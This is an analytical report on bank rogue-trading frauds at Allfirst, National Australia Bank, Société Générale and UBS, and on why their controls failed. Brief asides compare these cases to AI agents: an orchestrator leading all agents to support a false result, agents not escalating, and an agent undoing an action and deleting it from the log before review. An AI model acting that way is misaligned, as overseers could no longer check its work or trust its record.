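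Rusnak's superiors were poorly placed to correct this. Ray knew interest-rate trading well but had little experience with currencies. He defended Rusnak from questions and tried to have the risk assessment staff send him all their queries about Rusnak. Cronin had been a currency trader but left the supervision to Ray. He considered Rusnak a man of good character. The two men lived in the same town, attended the same church and served together on a parish school board. The front, middle and back offices all reported to Cronin, so he was responsible for both delivering trading profits and controlling the trading.

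AIB trusted Cronin, whom it had sent to Baltimore from Ireland. In May 2001 someone in the market told AIB that Allfirst was trading currencies very heavily. AIB's chief executive, Michael Buckley, called Cronin, who replied in writing that turnover had averaged $159 million a day. AIB was satisfied. In June Cronin began to receive daily reports of Rusnak's trading, which showed nearly $4 billion on some days.

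Staff could fail to act even when they had independent figures. Treasury risk control and the credit department both knew that Rusnak had exceeded the bank's $100 million credit limit for dealings with UBS by $86 million. The official explanation was "trader error". Each group thought that its job was to report such breaches and that the other group should investigate them.

### The calls that exposed Rusnak

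In early December 2001 a back-office supervisor noticed two trade tickets without confirmations on an employee's desk. The employee explained that the trades offset each other and were with Asian counterparties. The supervisor pointed out that the two options had different expiry dates and so did not offset. He says he told the employee to confirm these and all similar trades. The employee recalls only an instruction to look into it. The supervisor heard of no problem and assumed that the employee had confirmed the trades.

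Meanwhile Cronin had ordered Rusnak to reduce his use of the balance sheet to less than $150 million by the end of 2001. Rusnak did so, but in mid-January the figure jumped in one day to well over $200 million. Cronin also saw that December's currency turnover had been $25 billion. On 28 January 2002 he announced that Allfirst would close Rusnak's positions.

This news prompted the supervisor to ask on 30 January whether Rusnak was still trading. He found two more tickets without confirmations, and a search turned up 12 unconfirmed trades in all. That night the employee finally called the supposed counterparties in Asia, which either had no record of the options or did not trade such options.

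Rusnak promised to get written confirmations, and by the morning of 1 February all 12 were on the employee's desk. Rusnak had made them on his own computer, with counterfeit bank logos, and saved them in a file called "fake docs". The back-office staff thought they looked false and insisted on confirming the trades by telephone. Rusnak threatened to resign. Ray agreed that the documents looked odd, but warned that losing Rusnak's profits would mean job cuts in the back office. The staff still stayed until one or two o'clock in the morning on Monday, 4 February, trying to reach Rusnak and the counterparties. Rusnak did not come to work that day.

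AIB and Allfirst then checked all 71 of Rusnak's counterparties. Every trade with 19 Asian counterparties was fictitious. The reviewers found no fictitious trades with 47 others, and the remaining five had bought the real options that he had removed from the books. The fictitious assets were thus concentrated among the counterparties that the back office had stopped asking for confirmation. Rusnak later pleaded guilty and received a sentence of seven and a half years, according to The Treasurer (2004), a magazine for corporate treasurers.

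### Four traders at National Australia Bank

NAB had an opportunity to learn from Allfirst. According to a letter by NAB director Catherine Walter, in the papers of the Parliament of Australia, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) reported in May 2002 on why the Allied Irish case did not apply to NAB. In 2004 NAB asked PwC to investigate the bank's trading losses. Walter argued that this second report could not be called independent. She had an interest in the matter because she chaired the audit committee, which had received an early adverse report from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), Australia's bank regulator. But APRA also published its own report on the losses, and *NAB releases Apra report* notes that many of APRA's findings matched PwC's.

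Luke Duffy, the head of the currency options desk, worked in Melbourne with David Bullen and Vince Ficarra, while Gianni Gray worked in London. Greg Ansley, writing in the New Zealand Herald, says the four began betting together in October 2003 that the Australian and New Zealand dollars would stop rising against the US dollar. Both currencies kept rising. Rajwade (2004), in his account of the PwC report in *Internal control of derivatives*, dates the concealment to 2000–01, before that bet.

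The court cases give some idea of how the traders worked together. The NZ Herald reported that Bullen and Ficarra admitted entering fictitious trades but said they had followed instructions and thought the practice was common. Australia's securities regulator alleged that Gray had helped another trader enter a single fictitious option trade that created a false profit of more than US$111 million, according to *NAB 'rogue' currency options trader receives 16-month prison sentence*. Money Management's *NAB rogue traders jailed* reports that Bullen also influenced other dealers to process fictitious currency trades. The scheme therefore involved people outside the group of four, who may not have known about it.

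The four also shared a financial interest. NAB paid them bonuses totalling A$790,000 in September 2003. Finextra's *NAB rogue FX trader gaoled* reports that Duffy's share was A$129,338 after deductions and that he also helped secure bonuses for members of his team.

### The hour before the back office checked

The traders falsified results by recording real trades incorrectly, entering trades that did not exist, and using false rates to revalue their positions. The Treasurer explains that they exploited the bank's timetable by entering false trades or rates at about 8 a.m., in time to distort the previous day's profit or loss. The back office started checking at 9 a.m., so the traders had an hour to correct the rates or cancel the trades.

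Suppose the desk has bought US$100 million at US$0.70 per Australian dollar, paying A$142.9 million. Just before the valuation, a trader changes the rate in the system to 0.725. The purchase now appears to have cost A$137.9 million, and the desk shows a false profit of about A$4.9 million. After the valuation, the trader changes the rate back. At 9 a.m. the back office compares the entry with the counterparty's confirmation and finds no difference.

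The staff who did the valuation and the confirmation could all have been honest and competent, and the trick would still have worked, because the two departments looked at different versions of the same record. A change log that traders could not edit would have shown the rate moving before the valuation and moving back afterwards. The bank could also have used a single frozen copy of the record for both checks. The real loss reappeared as soon as the traders reversed the entry, so they had to hide it again the next day, along with any new losses.

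A daily comparison of the desk's profit with the bank's ledger might have caught this. But according to Finance Train's *Case Study*, staff reconciled the figures with the ledger only once a month, and NAB's front and back offices used different systems, which produced large differences in profit even without false entries. Those differences made a false entry harder to notice.

The traders may also have influenced the supposedly independent rates. FX Markets' *NAB "collusive broker" speculation grows* reports that PwC and APRA both point to evidence of collusion by unnamed outside parties who supplied NAB with revaluation rates. At least two traders had prepared schedules of rates, which someone emailed to these parties. If the parties sent the same figures back, NAB was checking the traders against their own numbers, as Allfirst had done, although at NAB the numbers would have appeared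 to come from outside the bank.

### Trades with only one side

In October 2003 the traders no longer needed the morning interval. According to *Learning lessons from NAB*, an editorial on Risk.net, a trader sent an email that junior back-office staff understood as permission to stop checking internal option trades (those between units of the bank). The staff stopped without telling their managers, and the traders noticed.

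The check that the back office dropped had tested only whether the two sides of an internal trade were equal and opposite, not whether the trade was valid, according to the PwC report quoted by Rajwade. It still made it difficult to invent a profit for the bank through an internal trade, because if one desk gained A$10 million, another had to lose A$10 million. Once the staff stopped matching the two sides, the traders could enter the gain without the loss.

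Leeson's internal trades at Barings had always left a matching loss in account 88888, but the NAB traders could now create a profit without a matching loss in a secret account. PwC found that the traders had concealed A$35 million of losses in September 2003, according to The Irish Times' *NAB traders exploited loopholes*. By 12 January 2004, the trading system contained false transactions worth A$185 million. NAB found another A$175 million of losses when it revalued the rest of the portfolio, according to East & Partners' *NAB confirms $360 million FX loss* (2004). The traders had also used their access to the middle office's pricing models to overvalue some options.

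The email was less serious than Rusnak's bullying and may not have been meant to deceive. But at both banks, a junior employee could abandon a control after hearing from the person it was supposed to check, and no manager had to approve the change. The Ludwig report recommended that all the groups that approve new products should also approve significant changes to operating procedures.

### Limits that managers did not believe

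Rusnak corrupted the inputs to his VaR figure so that he seemed to stay within the limit. At NAB, the risk reports did show breaches. The options desk had a VaR limit of A$3.25 million, and Skeers (2004), in *Australia's largest bank shaken by speculative trading losses*, counts 800 breaches of the desk's limits. Gary Dillon, the head of foreign exchange and the four traders' direct supervisor, signed off repeated breaches of the VaR limit. Over two years, nobody escalated the breaches to the chief executive, according to *NAB publishes report on options losses*.

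The managers had a weak reason for ignoring the figures. The risk department had struggled for three years to calculate VaR for currency options, and the bank generally regarded the results as unreliable. The bank upgraded the system in October 2003, but managers also dismissed the new figures, which were consistently above the limit.

Managers repeatedly excused the breaches by saying that the risk figures were unreliable. But an unreliable figure can be too low as easily as too high, so poor measurement was a reason to reduce the positions or examine them by other means. APRA found that NAB had no formal policy for handling breaches, which made it easier for a supervisor to approve one more. Supervisors mostly looked at headline profit, which the traders were falsifying.

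The bank had plenty of formal oversight. Five committees had some responsibility for risk, two of them at board level. Internal audit and APRA gave warnings, as did other banks that were worried about the desk's large and unusual trades. PwC criticised a preoccupation with process over substance and described aggressive attitudes and a culture that did not welcome bad news, according to East & Partners' *Heads roll at NAB as PwC reveals litany of errors* (2004).

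Junior employees raised the alarm in January 2004, after the formal checks had failed to stop false entries that had become enormous. Ansley reports that one colleague told a superior about his suspicions, and the matter went up to the chief executive. NAB announced its first estimate of the loss on 13 January. The new chief executive, John Stewart, later credited the whistleblowers. According to *NAB to reopen options desk*, NAB had to improve its control of internal trades and confirmations and find a reliable source of revaluation rates before the desk could reopen. National Australia Bank's *NAB completes foreign exchange options trading remedial action program* (2006) records that APRA did not close the last of the required changes until December 2006.

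### Separate staff, same evidence

A separate checker adds little if the evidence comes from the person being checked. In August 2000, about half of Allfirst's currency options were fictitious. Given 100 such options, 50 real and 50 fictitious, a clerk who accepted the trader's explanation would approve them all, and half of the approved trades would be fictitious. A second clerk who reviewed the same explanation would not change that. If a clerk instead called the counterparties, and the calls caught 95% of the fictitious trades, the clerk would approve the 50 real trades and two or three fictitious ones, so only about 5% of the approved trades would be fictitious.

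Any check can therefore be judged by whether a false entry would change its result. Rusnak's forged confirmations show that even a document bearing another bank's name may fail this test if the trader delivers it. The employee who calculated his VaR worked in a different department, but her spreadsheet took figures from his computer.

Getting independent evidence at Allfirst required a $10,000 data feed and some telephone calls at night. That was very little compared with the $691 million loss, but before the loss managers were comparing it with the expected revenue of a small trading operation, only $1 million to $2 million a year. The investigators concluded that a business of that size could not earn enough to pay for adequate controls, and suggested that AIB consider closing it.

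### When several people are in on it

NAB also shows that segregation of duties designed against one wrongdoer may not stop several. However, all four traders worked in the front office, and as far as the published findings show, they misled the back office and did not recruit it. A back office with its own evidence could therefore have caught four traders as easily as one.

The traders' collusion weakened other protections. Duffy was supposed to supervise the desk, so the manager closest to the trades was part of the scheme. Under a US guideline, bank traders should stop trading for two weeks a year so that someone else takes over their positions and may notice a problem. Rusnak got round this by trading from his computer while on vacation. Accomplices would not need to, because one could cover for another. At Société Générale, investigators later had to consider whether a trader's assistant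 had helped him.

The economist Jean Tirole modelled this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The owner sees how much the worker produces but cannot tell whether a good result came from hard work or from an easy job. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof, which he can hide but not forge. If the owner learns that the job was easy, the worker loses his extra pay, so he is willing to pay the supervisor to hide the proof. A supervisor on a fixed salary has no financial reason to refuse.

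The owner in Tirole's model expects this and has two main remedies. The owner can pay the supervisor more for damaging evidence than the worker could offer for hiding it. The owner can also make the worker's pay depend less on results, which leaves the worker less to gain from a secret deal.

Suppose a trader expects a bonus of $220,000, roughly what Allfirst owed Rusnak for 2001, and a clerk has proof that one of his trades is fictitious. If the clerk reports it, the trader loses the bonus. He cannot openly give the clerk money, so he offers favours, and each dollar he spends on them is worth only 60 cents to the clerk. If he spends the whole bonus on favours, they are worth $132,000 to the clerk, so the bank has to offer at least that much for a report. If the bank halves the bonus, the reward can fall to $66,000. If it keeps the full bonus but moves clerks around so often that a dollar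 of favours is worth only 20 cents, the reward can fall to $44,000.

The same calculation can include threats. If the clerk expects a report to cost him $40,000 in lost earnings, because the trader may get him fired, the original reward has to rise from $132,000 to $172,000. The investigators mention no reward at Allfirst, and clerks who asked questions there faced abuse. The model fits Allfirst only loosely, though, because the investigators had no firm basis for saying that anyone else in the treasury knew about the fraud, and a clerk can suppress evidence out of fear or convenience without understanding what it proves.

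NAB is a better fit, with Duffy as the supervisor. The false profits helped increase everyone's bonus, so the bank was paying for the collusion and the traders did not need to bribe him.

The model assumes that nobody can forge evidence, but a bank that paid $132,000 for every report of a fictitious trade would have to worry about invented accusations. It is often easier to send the evidence to people who have no share in the trader's bonus and do not depend on the trader's goodwill. For AI agents, which receive no bonuses, a shared instruction may matter more than a bribe. Bullen and Ficarra said they had acted under instructions, and an orchestrator that gives every agent in a team the same wrong instruction could likewise get them all to support the same false result.

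## Société Générale, 2008: 74 alerts and the check that worked

Back-office staff at Allfirst and National Australia Bank stopped checking the trades that mattered, but staff at the French bank Société Générale kept checking. Between June 2006 and January 2008 they raised 74 alerts about the trades of Jérôme Kerviel, who dealt in share-index products in Paris. He usually had an answer or cancelled the trade, and they asked nothing more. One of the last alerts led a colleague to contact the bank Kerviel had named as the other side of eight large trades, and that bank did not recognise the trades. Société Générale lost €4.9 billion.

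The fullest account is Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's own inspectors. They had the trading records, archived emails and recorded telephone calls, but could not question Kerviel's assistant, who was part of a criminal investigation, or his former manager, who had left the bank. Their employer also had an interest in appearing deceived rather than careless. PwC (2008) reviewed the control weaknesses for the bank's board but did not repeat the investigation.

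### A trader who knew the checks

Kerviel joined the bank in 2000 and spent five years in its middle offices before becoming a trader in 2005, according to Société Générale's *Explanatory note about the exceptional fraud* (2008). The bank's *Les 10 points clés pour comprendre l'affaire Jérôme Kerviel* (2016), a public defence of its conduct, states that he had been a trading assistant for more than two years and had many personal contacts among the control staff.

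His desk sold turbo warrants, which are bets on a share or an index that end early if the price reaches a set barrier. The desk hedged them with shares and index futures. Its eight members shared an overnight limit of €125 million on their net position.

In July 2005 Kerviel's manager found that he held about €10 million of unhedged shares in the insurer Allianz and reprimanded him, but did not notice the fictitious trades he was using to hide the position. In January 2007 Kerviel began selling large numbers of futures on the DAX, the main German share index, which would pay off if the index fell. This bet reached €5.5 billion by the end of March, was €2.5 billion down in June, and grew to more than €30 billion in July. By the end of the year he had closed all his index positions with a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion. From 2 January 2008 he bet on a rise instead, buying €49 billion of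 index futures in two and a half weeks. The bank lost €6.4 billion when it closed them.

Leeson and Rusnak mainly had losses to hide. Kerviel also had to hide profits, because a gain of hundreds of millions on a low-risk desk would have revealed the size of his bets.

### Three kinds of false entry

Kerviel's futures were real. He traded them on exchanges and the bank recorded them. He falsified the trades that appeared to offset them.

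Most of his false entries were fictitious trades that made a real position look hedged. If he had sold €30 billion of DAX futures, he could enter a fictitious purchase of the same size, and the risk system would then report a net position near zero. The gross total would have been €60 billion, but the bank had no control on gross totals. The inspectors counted 947 of these fictitious trades and could not be sure they had found them all.

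Confirmation should have exposed them. But in 743 of the 947 trades, the counterparty field was blank or held a placeholder such as "pending", which staff legitimately used when a new client's details were missing. A few of the blanks may have been honest mistakes. The front-office system included trades with placeholders when it calculated risk, but the back-office systems did not process them, so nobody tried to confirm them. Another 202 trades were with internal counterparties, nearly all with a subsidiary called ClickOptions. Trades with ClickOptions needed no confirmation, and staff reconciled its books with the parent's only once a month. Only two trades named an outside bank.

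Kerviel also entered trades with start dates weeks ahead. Back offices customarily confirm such trades only a few days before they take effect. He cancelled them before then and entered new ones. Nobody at the bank reviewed cancelled trades. A trader at UBS later used similar techniques.

To hide a profit or loss that he had already realised, Kerviel entered pairs of fake trades that offset each other. On 1 March 2007 he recorded buying 2,266,500 SolarWorld shares at €63 each and selling the same number at €53. The pair left no position for the risk staff to notice, but it created a false loss of about €22.7 million. The inspectors counted 115 transactions of this type. To keep them from being confirmed, Kerviel used the same placeholders, internal counterparties and distant dates.

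The accounts of his main DAX portfolio show why he wanted a false loss. In February 2007 the portfolio really made about €45 million, including €42.4 million from DAX futures. Fictitious forward contracts reduced this by €21.4 million and a SolarWorld loss by another €22.6 million, so the portfolio reported a profit of just under €1 million. (The inspectors date the SolarWorld pair to 1 March, but the February figures include a loss almost exactly matching it.) In March the €22.6 million came back as a gain, as it would when he cancelled the pair. By then he needed the gain, because the futures had lost €29.9 million that month.

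Kerviel's third method was to enter provisions, which adjust the value the front-office system calculates. Trading assistants used them to correct errors in pricing models, usually by tens or hundreds of thousands of euros. The inspectors found at least nine fraudulent ones, ranging from €63 million to €1.49 billion. Staff checked provisions only at the end of the month, and all but one of the nine were entered and removed within a month.

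The bank allowed only assistants to enter provisions, but its computer system did not stop traders from entering them. Blocking traders in the system would not have been enough, because seven of the nine provisions were entered under the login of Kerviel's assistant, who was allowed to enter them. The bank said in January 2008 that Kerviel had misappropriated colleagues' access codes, but the inspectors found no case in which he had used a colleague's login without that person's knowledge.

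### What staff did with the alerts

The inspectors counted as an alert any email exchange in which control staff raised an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. They found a direct link to the fraud in 39 of the 74 alerts. In another 25 the link was indirect, typically because his fraudulent trades were only part of the cause of the anomaly. They could not link the other 10 to the fraud. The table groups the alerts in their list by the check that produced them.

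| Check | Alerts | Direct link | Indirect link | No link found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-office records against back-office records | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Front-office results against the accounts | 13 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Books of group companies against each other | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Details of newly entered trades | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Market-risk limits and reports | 25 | 2 | 18 | 5 |
| Review of large changes in the accounts | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
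| Other checks | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 74 | 39 | 25 | 10 |

Some press accounts give a higher total. *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, a Risk.net article, attributes a count of 93 to the inspectors' interim report. But that report, which Société Générale published with its *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), lists 75 alerts. The inspectors later revised the count to 74, though the bank still used 75 in 2016. Nobody seems to have explained the 93, but it may come from a misreading of the interim report, where 93 is the percentage of one group of fictitious share trades that Kerviel had booked against two counterparties.

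Comparing records worked well for finding false entries. Three kinds of reconciliation produced 26 of the 39 alerts directly linked to the fraud. Market-risk staff raised the most alerts, but Kerviel's fictitious trades had already distorted the figures they were watching. The staff blamed the anomalies on recurring problems with recording trades, told Kerviel and his superiors about any breach, and made sure the figure returned to normal.

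The weakness was in how staff followed up on the alerts. The inspectors found only three cases in which staff had failed to follow procedure. But the procedures required staff to clear discrepancies, and Kerviel could help them do so by cancelling or changing a trade. PwC concluded that staff had confused resolving a discrepancy with checking whether the explanation for it was true. In February 2007, for example, the back office found that one of Kerviel's futures trades, which was fictitious, did not match the records of Fimat, the group's brokerage subsidiary. The back office stopped pursuing the discrepancy when the middle office emailed that the trade would be cancelled.

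Staff came closer to catching Kerviel that spring. In April a comparison with the accounts showed an unexplained difference of €95 million, nearly all of it from three DAX futures entries with a pending counterparty. Kerviel blamed turbo warrants that had reached their barriers, and in May he forwarded forged emails from other banks to support his story. That month staff raised a discrepancy involving 74,000 DAX futures, worth almost €15 billion at roughly €200,000 a contract. The desk's limit was €125 million. Kerviel's explanations for the anomalies were inconsistent, and this time the middle office told two managers above his direct supervisor about them, but neither manager reacted.

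The differences with ClickOptions grew even faster. Accounting staff found a difference of €7 million in April 2007, one of €242 million in May, and two of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion in June. They asked the operations department, as their procedure required, and it told them that someone had entered the wrong counterparty. They did not tell their superiors, a failure to escalate that also occurs in teams of AI agents.

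The inspectors' own list of alerts only partly supports their argument that Kerviel varied his techniques so that he would seldom face the same person twice. One middle-office employee raised seven of the ten alerts about differences between front- and back-office records, and one accounting employee raised four of the five about group companies. A third employee received four of Kerviel's seven forged emails. These employees had enough information to notice a pattern, but their procedures did not require them to look for one, and the bank had no system for combining alerts from different departments. They were also overworked, because trading volumes had doubled in a year and the middle office was short of staff throughout 2007.

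### Absent managers, unexplained cash and letters from the exchange

Kerviel's direct manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank had no replacement until April. For those two and a half months, the desk's most senior trader formally approved most of its monthly results without really checking them. In March, Kerviel approved the results of his own main portfolio. His large bets on the DAX began in these weeks.

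The new manager had no specific knowledge of trading. He checked that the desk's net position stayed within its limit, but Kerviel was falsifying that figure. He did not regularly look at the database of individual trades, which the inspectors thought would have exposed the fraud. He told them he had trusted his traders to answer questions.

He and his superiors also asked too little about Kerviel's profits. Kerviel's declared earnings rose from €7 million in 2006 to €43 million in 2007, which was 59% of the desk's total. He attributed €25 million of the 2007 figure to exploiting mispriced turbo warrants from competing banks. When the inspectors reconstructed those trades one by one, they could account for only about €3 million. The bank had given him a €300,000 bonus, half what he had asked for but five times the previous year's. The head of the wider trading group, Delta One, had four times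 raised Kerviel's reluctance to take holidays, and had accepted his explanation that his father had died.

At Barings, London should have caught Leeson by asking why he needed so much cash. Kerviel's futures also required cash, but Société Générale paid the margin for all its traders together, in one daily sum to each clearing firm. The back office checked whether the bill from Fimat, one of those firms, matched the bank's own records. Kerviel had recorded his futures, so the check did not expose him. Matching two records does not show that the trader had permission to make the trades.

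Breaking the payments down by trader would have revealed much more. From April 2007, Kerviel's main portfolio accounted for an average of a quarter of the deposits required by Fimat's Frankfurt office, and for as much as 60% in early November. Fimat's daily statement listed his account separately, but the staff who received it did not know that the account belonged only to his portfolio. A monthly breakdown of the financing costs went to an executive five levels above him, who was too senior to study it in detail. In the first 18 days of January 2008, the back office had to top up the deposits with more than €500 million in cash five times, compared with once in all of 2007.

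In November 2007 Eurex, the exchange on which Kerviel traded DAX futures, also sent the bank two letters about his activity. Among other things, it asked about his purchase of 6,000 DAX futures, worth nearly €1.2 billion, within two hours. The compliance department passed Kerviel's explanations to his manager to verify, but the manager did not react. In December the department offered Eurex a conference call but received no reply.

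The Paris prosecutor later said that Kerviel had used a fake document to answer the bank's questions about the Eurex warning (Clark, 2008, *Eurex warned Société Générale of suspect Kerviel trades in November*). None of the seven forged emails on the inspectors' list dates from November, so the fake document may not be one of them.

Fimat had also opened an investigation that November because one of its desks was earning much more from Kerviel's orders. Its investigators suggested contacting Société Générale about the volume, but Fimat's management thought this was premature.

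### The assistant

Kerviel's assistant recorded his trades and was supposed to do the first checks on them. The assistant reported to the operations division, so Kerviel formally had no authority over him. But the inspectors found the assistant had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades, as well as the seven provisions. On 31 December 2007 he emailed Kerviel a valuation of €1,464,129,513, close to the hidden profit. The inspectors thought the assistant could not have calculated this figure without knowing about the fictitious trades.

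In July 2007 the middle office asked Kerviel's assistant about a discrepancy. The assistant asked Kerviel and passed on his answer unchanged. Other departments normally took questions about Kerviel's trades to the assistant first, so an answer from him looked like independent support.

The inspectors found no sign of collusion in their interim report. In their final report they described indications of it but left the question to the courts. In August 2009 the investigating judges dropped the case against the assistant and sent only Kerviel to trial. But even an innocent assistant was no independent check on Kerviel if he entered what Kerviel asked for and repeated what Kerviel told him.

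### January 2008, day by day

At the end of 2007 Kerviel had no open index positions, but he had to keep a profit of nearly €1.5 billion out of the year-end accounts. On 31 December the books included eight fictitious forwards with ClickOptions that showed a loss of about the same size. Because ClickOptions belonged to the Société Générale group, the forwards did not appear in the daily report on counterparty risk, the risk that the other side of a trade fails to pay.

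On Wednesday, 2 January, Kerviel asked operations staff to change the counterparty to Baader, a small outside broker. He probably wanted to avoid the next reconciliation with ClickOptions. Baader also had no collateral agreement with the bank, so nobody would expect margin payments on the trades. The next day he sent the middle office a forged document setting out the terms of the trades. An employee noticed that the buying and selling sides were reversed. The employee settled this with a telephone call and then an email, and the change went through.

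Failed data transfers delayed the daily risk report, so the trades first appeared in it on Monday, 7 January. The estimated counterparty risk on Baader was €2.3 billion, so high that the risk staff suspected an error. On 8 January they passed the alert to a support team in the front office. A member of that team asked Kerviel to explain the trades. He replied that they represented "the give up of puts made late", that he owed the counterparty money, and that he would rebook them soon. She later admitted that she had not understood his answer.

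A colleague took over on 9 January and asked Kerviel twice to fix the problem. At 19:44 Kerviel replied that he had cancelled the trades. On 10 January the alert disappeared from the report, and both departments treated the problem as solved. The same day the assistant entered the provision of €1.49 billion, which hid the profit again.

But at 11:47 on 8 January, about 32 hours before Kerviel reported the cancellation, the back office had sent a routine data file to the accounting department. Accounting staff used it to calculate how much capital the bank needed to hold against its risks. Their first attempt failed on 10 January. By Tuesday, 15 January, they had a result far higher than they expected. The eight trades had added about €3 billion to the division's risk-weighted assets, the figure on which the capital requirement depends.

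The accounting employee who noticed this asked the front-office support team about it, and the team replied that Kerviel had cancelled the trades. The employee then asked other colleagues whether the trades still counted at 31 December, and asked Kerviel what had replaced them. Kerviel did not answer properly and falsely claimed that another accounting team had approved his treatment of the trades. The employee could not follow his explanation and told a manager.

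On 16 January several departments passed the question among themselves. The middle office replied that it had received confirmations, but Kerviel had forged them. An accounting specialist phoned him several times and still could not understand him. That evening another accountant decided they needed to meet him "very urgently" the next day.

By the meeting on 17 January, Kerviel had learned that the capital figure was so high because there was no collateral agreement with Baader. He now said the real counterparty was a large bank, which reduced the figure to about €390 million. Two employees called him after the meeting and asked for a signed contract or a document that the legal department had approved.

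On Friday, 18 January, accounting staff alerted the front office. An employee there, surprised by the size of the trades and the use of a broker, went to see Kerviel in person and kept pressing him when his answers were unclear. Kerviel sent him a forged email from the large bank. At a meeting that evening, a colleague who knew someone at the large bank suggested calling that contact the next day.

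On Saturday the large bank did not recognise the trades. Kerviel eventually admitted to creating fictitious trades. By Sunday afternoon Société Générale knew that he had exposed it to about €50 billion of index futures, more than its capital. It closed the positions from Monday to Wednesday, in falling markets, and announced the loss on Thursday, 24 January.

Until that weekend, his colleagues had been asking about eight trades that hid the previous year's profit, while he was building up the much larger bet.

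### Why cancelling the trades did not end the matter

Both January investigations concerned the same eight trades. The risk alert was about the bank's current exposure to Baader, which Kerviel could reduce to zero by cancelling the trades. The accounting staff needed to know what the trades had been at the end of December, and they were working from a copy of the data that he could not change, so cancelling the trades in January did not settle their inquiry.

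Accounting staff also had to decide how to treat the trades in the capital calculation, so they had a reason to keep asking when they did not understand Kerviel's answers, while the support team only needed to clear the alert. The accounting employee involved a manager on the first day, and within three days the question had reached people with enough authority to press Kerviel and call another bank.

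Asking the supposed counterparty directly settled the matter, as it had at Allfirst. The middle office had accepted Kerviel's forged documents as confirmation from Baader, but his colleague contacted someone he already knew at the large bank.

A similar call could have exposed Kerviel six months earlier. In July 2007, fictitious trades with the same large bank used up $760 million of its $1.23 billion limit and set off a counterparty-risk alert. The same support team handled the alert, and one member received a forged email in the large bank's name. The bank did not discover the forgery until 2008.

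The discovery in January depended partly on luck. If the data file had gone out two days later, the cancelled trades would probably not have been in it. Kerviel could also have kept the capital figure much lower by naming the large bank from the start. He had chosen a broker that would not ask for collateral, and the lack of collateral made the trades conspicuous in the capital calculation.

A bank can rely less on luck by keeping a record of cancelled trades and having someone ask the counterparty about the large ones. Société Générale started to monitor cancellations and gross positions after the fraud, but PwC called the bank's early progress "mixed" because the controls on gross size were still not working properly across the company (Davies, 2008, *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*). AI agents need a similar record of undone actions, because a reviewer can't ask about an action that an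 agent has undone and removed from the log before the daily review.

### What Kerviel's superiors knew

Kerviel admitted entering fictitious trades but claimed his superiors knew about his excesses. The inspectors found that neither his superiors nor his colleagues knew how he hid his positions or how large they were. But they also found that his first manager had tolerated smaller bets. From November 2004 the two men exchanged emails about speculative positions that Kerviel opened and closed within a day, although these trades had nothing to do with his job.

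Some people in the justice system doubted that the bank had known so little. Orange's *Questions grow over SocGen's 2.2 billion euro tax rebate in Kerviel affair* describes a document that accountant Cédric Bourgeois wrote for prosecutors in May 2008. Because of the number of alerts in 2007, Bourgeois found it "barely plausible" that Kerviel's direct manager had not known. He also quoted Eurex's head of surveillance, who thought the bank must have known about the positions because it had paid the margin calls. In Atlantico's *Affaire Kerviel* (2016), a magistrate says the bank obviously knew.

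The margin payments are weak evidence, because the staff who made them saw only totals. Kerviel's forgeries are also inconclusive, because he sent most of the forged emails to control staff, whom he would have had to deceive even if his manager had been on his side.

Kerviel's early statements count against him. According to Société Générale's 2016 account, he told the investigating judges that he had masked his exposure and that the bank therefore did not know his positions. The bank was a party to the dispute, but it was quoting the judges' order sending him to trial. It is also hard to see why a manager would knowingly let one trader risk more than the bank's entire capital. More likely, managers knew Kerviel sometimes broke the rules, liked his results and did not look closely enough to see the rest.

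In 2010 a criminal court convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, forgery and fraudulently entering data, and ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion. An appeal court upheld both rulings in 2012. In March 2014 France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, confirmed the conviction but overturned the damages, because the lower courts had not taken the bank's own failings into account. France's Banking Commission had fined the bank €4 million for those failings in 2008.

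The bank also had a tax reason to resist blame. It had received €2.2 billion in tax relief on the loss, which French law does not allow if a company's own control failures led to the loss. When the Versailles court of appeal reconsidered the damages in June 2016, the advocate general, who represented the state, argued that the bank should receive no damages because its failings had made the fraud possible or easier. That September the court held Kerviel partly responsible for the loss and ordered him to pay €1 million.

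## UBS, 2011, and Macquarie, 2020–2022: known gaps left open

The Swiss bank UBS and the Australian bank Macquarie had both already written down several of the weaknesses that traders in London used to deceive them. In 2008 Société Générale published an account of how Jérôme Kerviel had hidden his positions behind internal counterparties, distant dates and cancelled trades. UBS reviewed its own defences that July. A few months later Kweku Adoboli, a trader in its London office, began hiding trades by similar methods. He continued until September 2011 and lost the bank $2.3 billion. From 2020 to 2022 Travis Klein, a junior trader at Macquarie in London, hid losses with fictitious future-dated trades.

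The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's regulator, fined UBS £29.7 million. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) relies largely on an investigation by an independent firm, for which UBS had paid about £16 million. Because UBS settled early, the FSA reduced the fine from £42.4 million and the findings never went before a tribunal.

### Three ways to hide a position

Adoboli started in UBS's back office, where he reconciled other people's trades, and later joined a desk that dealt in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which usually track an index. The desk could also trade for the bank itself, up to a net position of $50 million overnight or $100 million during the day. Adoboli used index futures to make much larger bets on American and European share prices.

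One of his methods was to book real trades late. The futures went into the settlement system, but he delayed entering them in the front office's risk system. Suppose he buys 10,000 contracts and the bank loses €5 million on them that afternoon. The day's profit figure leaves out the loss because the risk system does not yet contain the purchase. He has a little time to win the money back or hide the loss another way.

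He also entered fictitious internal trades. The risk system accepted "internal" as a counterparty without the name of a desk and did not create a matching entry for anyone else. A fictitious sale of 10,000 contracts to "internal" would cancel a real purchase of the same size in his desk's risk report, and no other desk would show a purchase. At National Australia Bank, traders could do this only after the back office stopped comparing the two sides of internal trades, whereas UBS's risk system did not require a second side.

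Adoboli invented ETF trades, some with settlement dates so far ahead that no money or shares would be due for weeks. UBS required staff in its equities business to confirm with the counterparty any trade due to settle more than 15 days after it was made. After the fraud, UBS (2011) admitted that this control had not been operating at the end of 2010. The bank's check on changes to such trades had also stopped working effectively, and its trade-entry systems did not automatically flag trades that were very large or priced far from the market.

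### Weaknesses that UBS thought it had fixed

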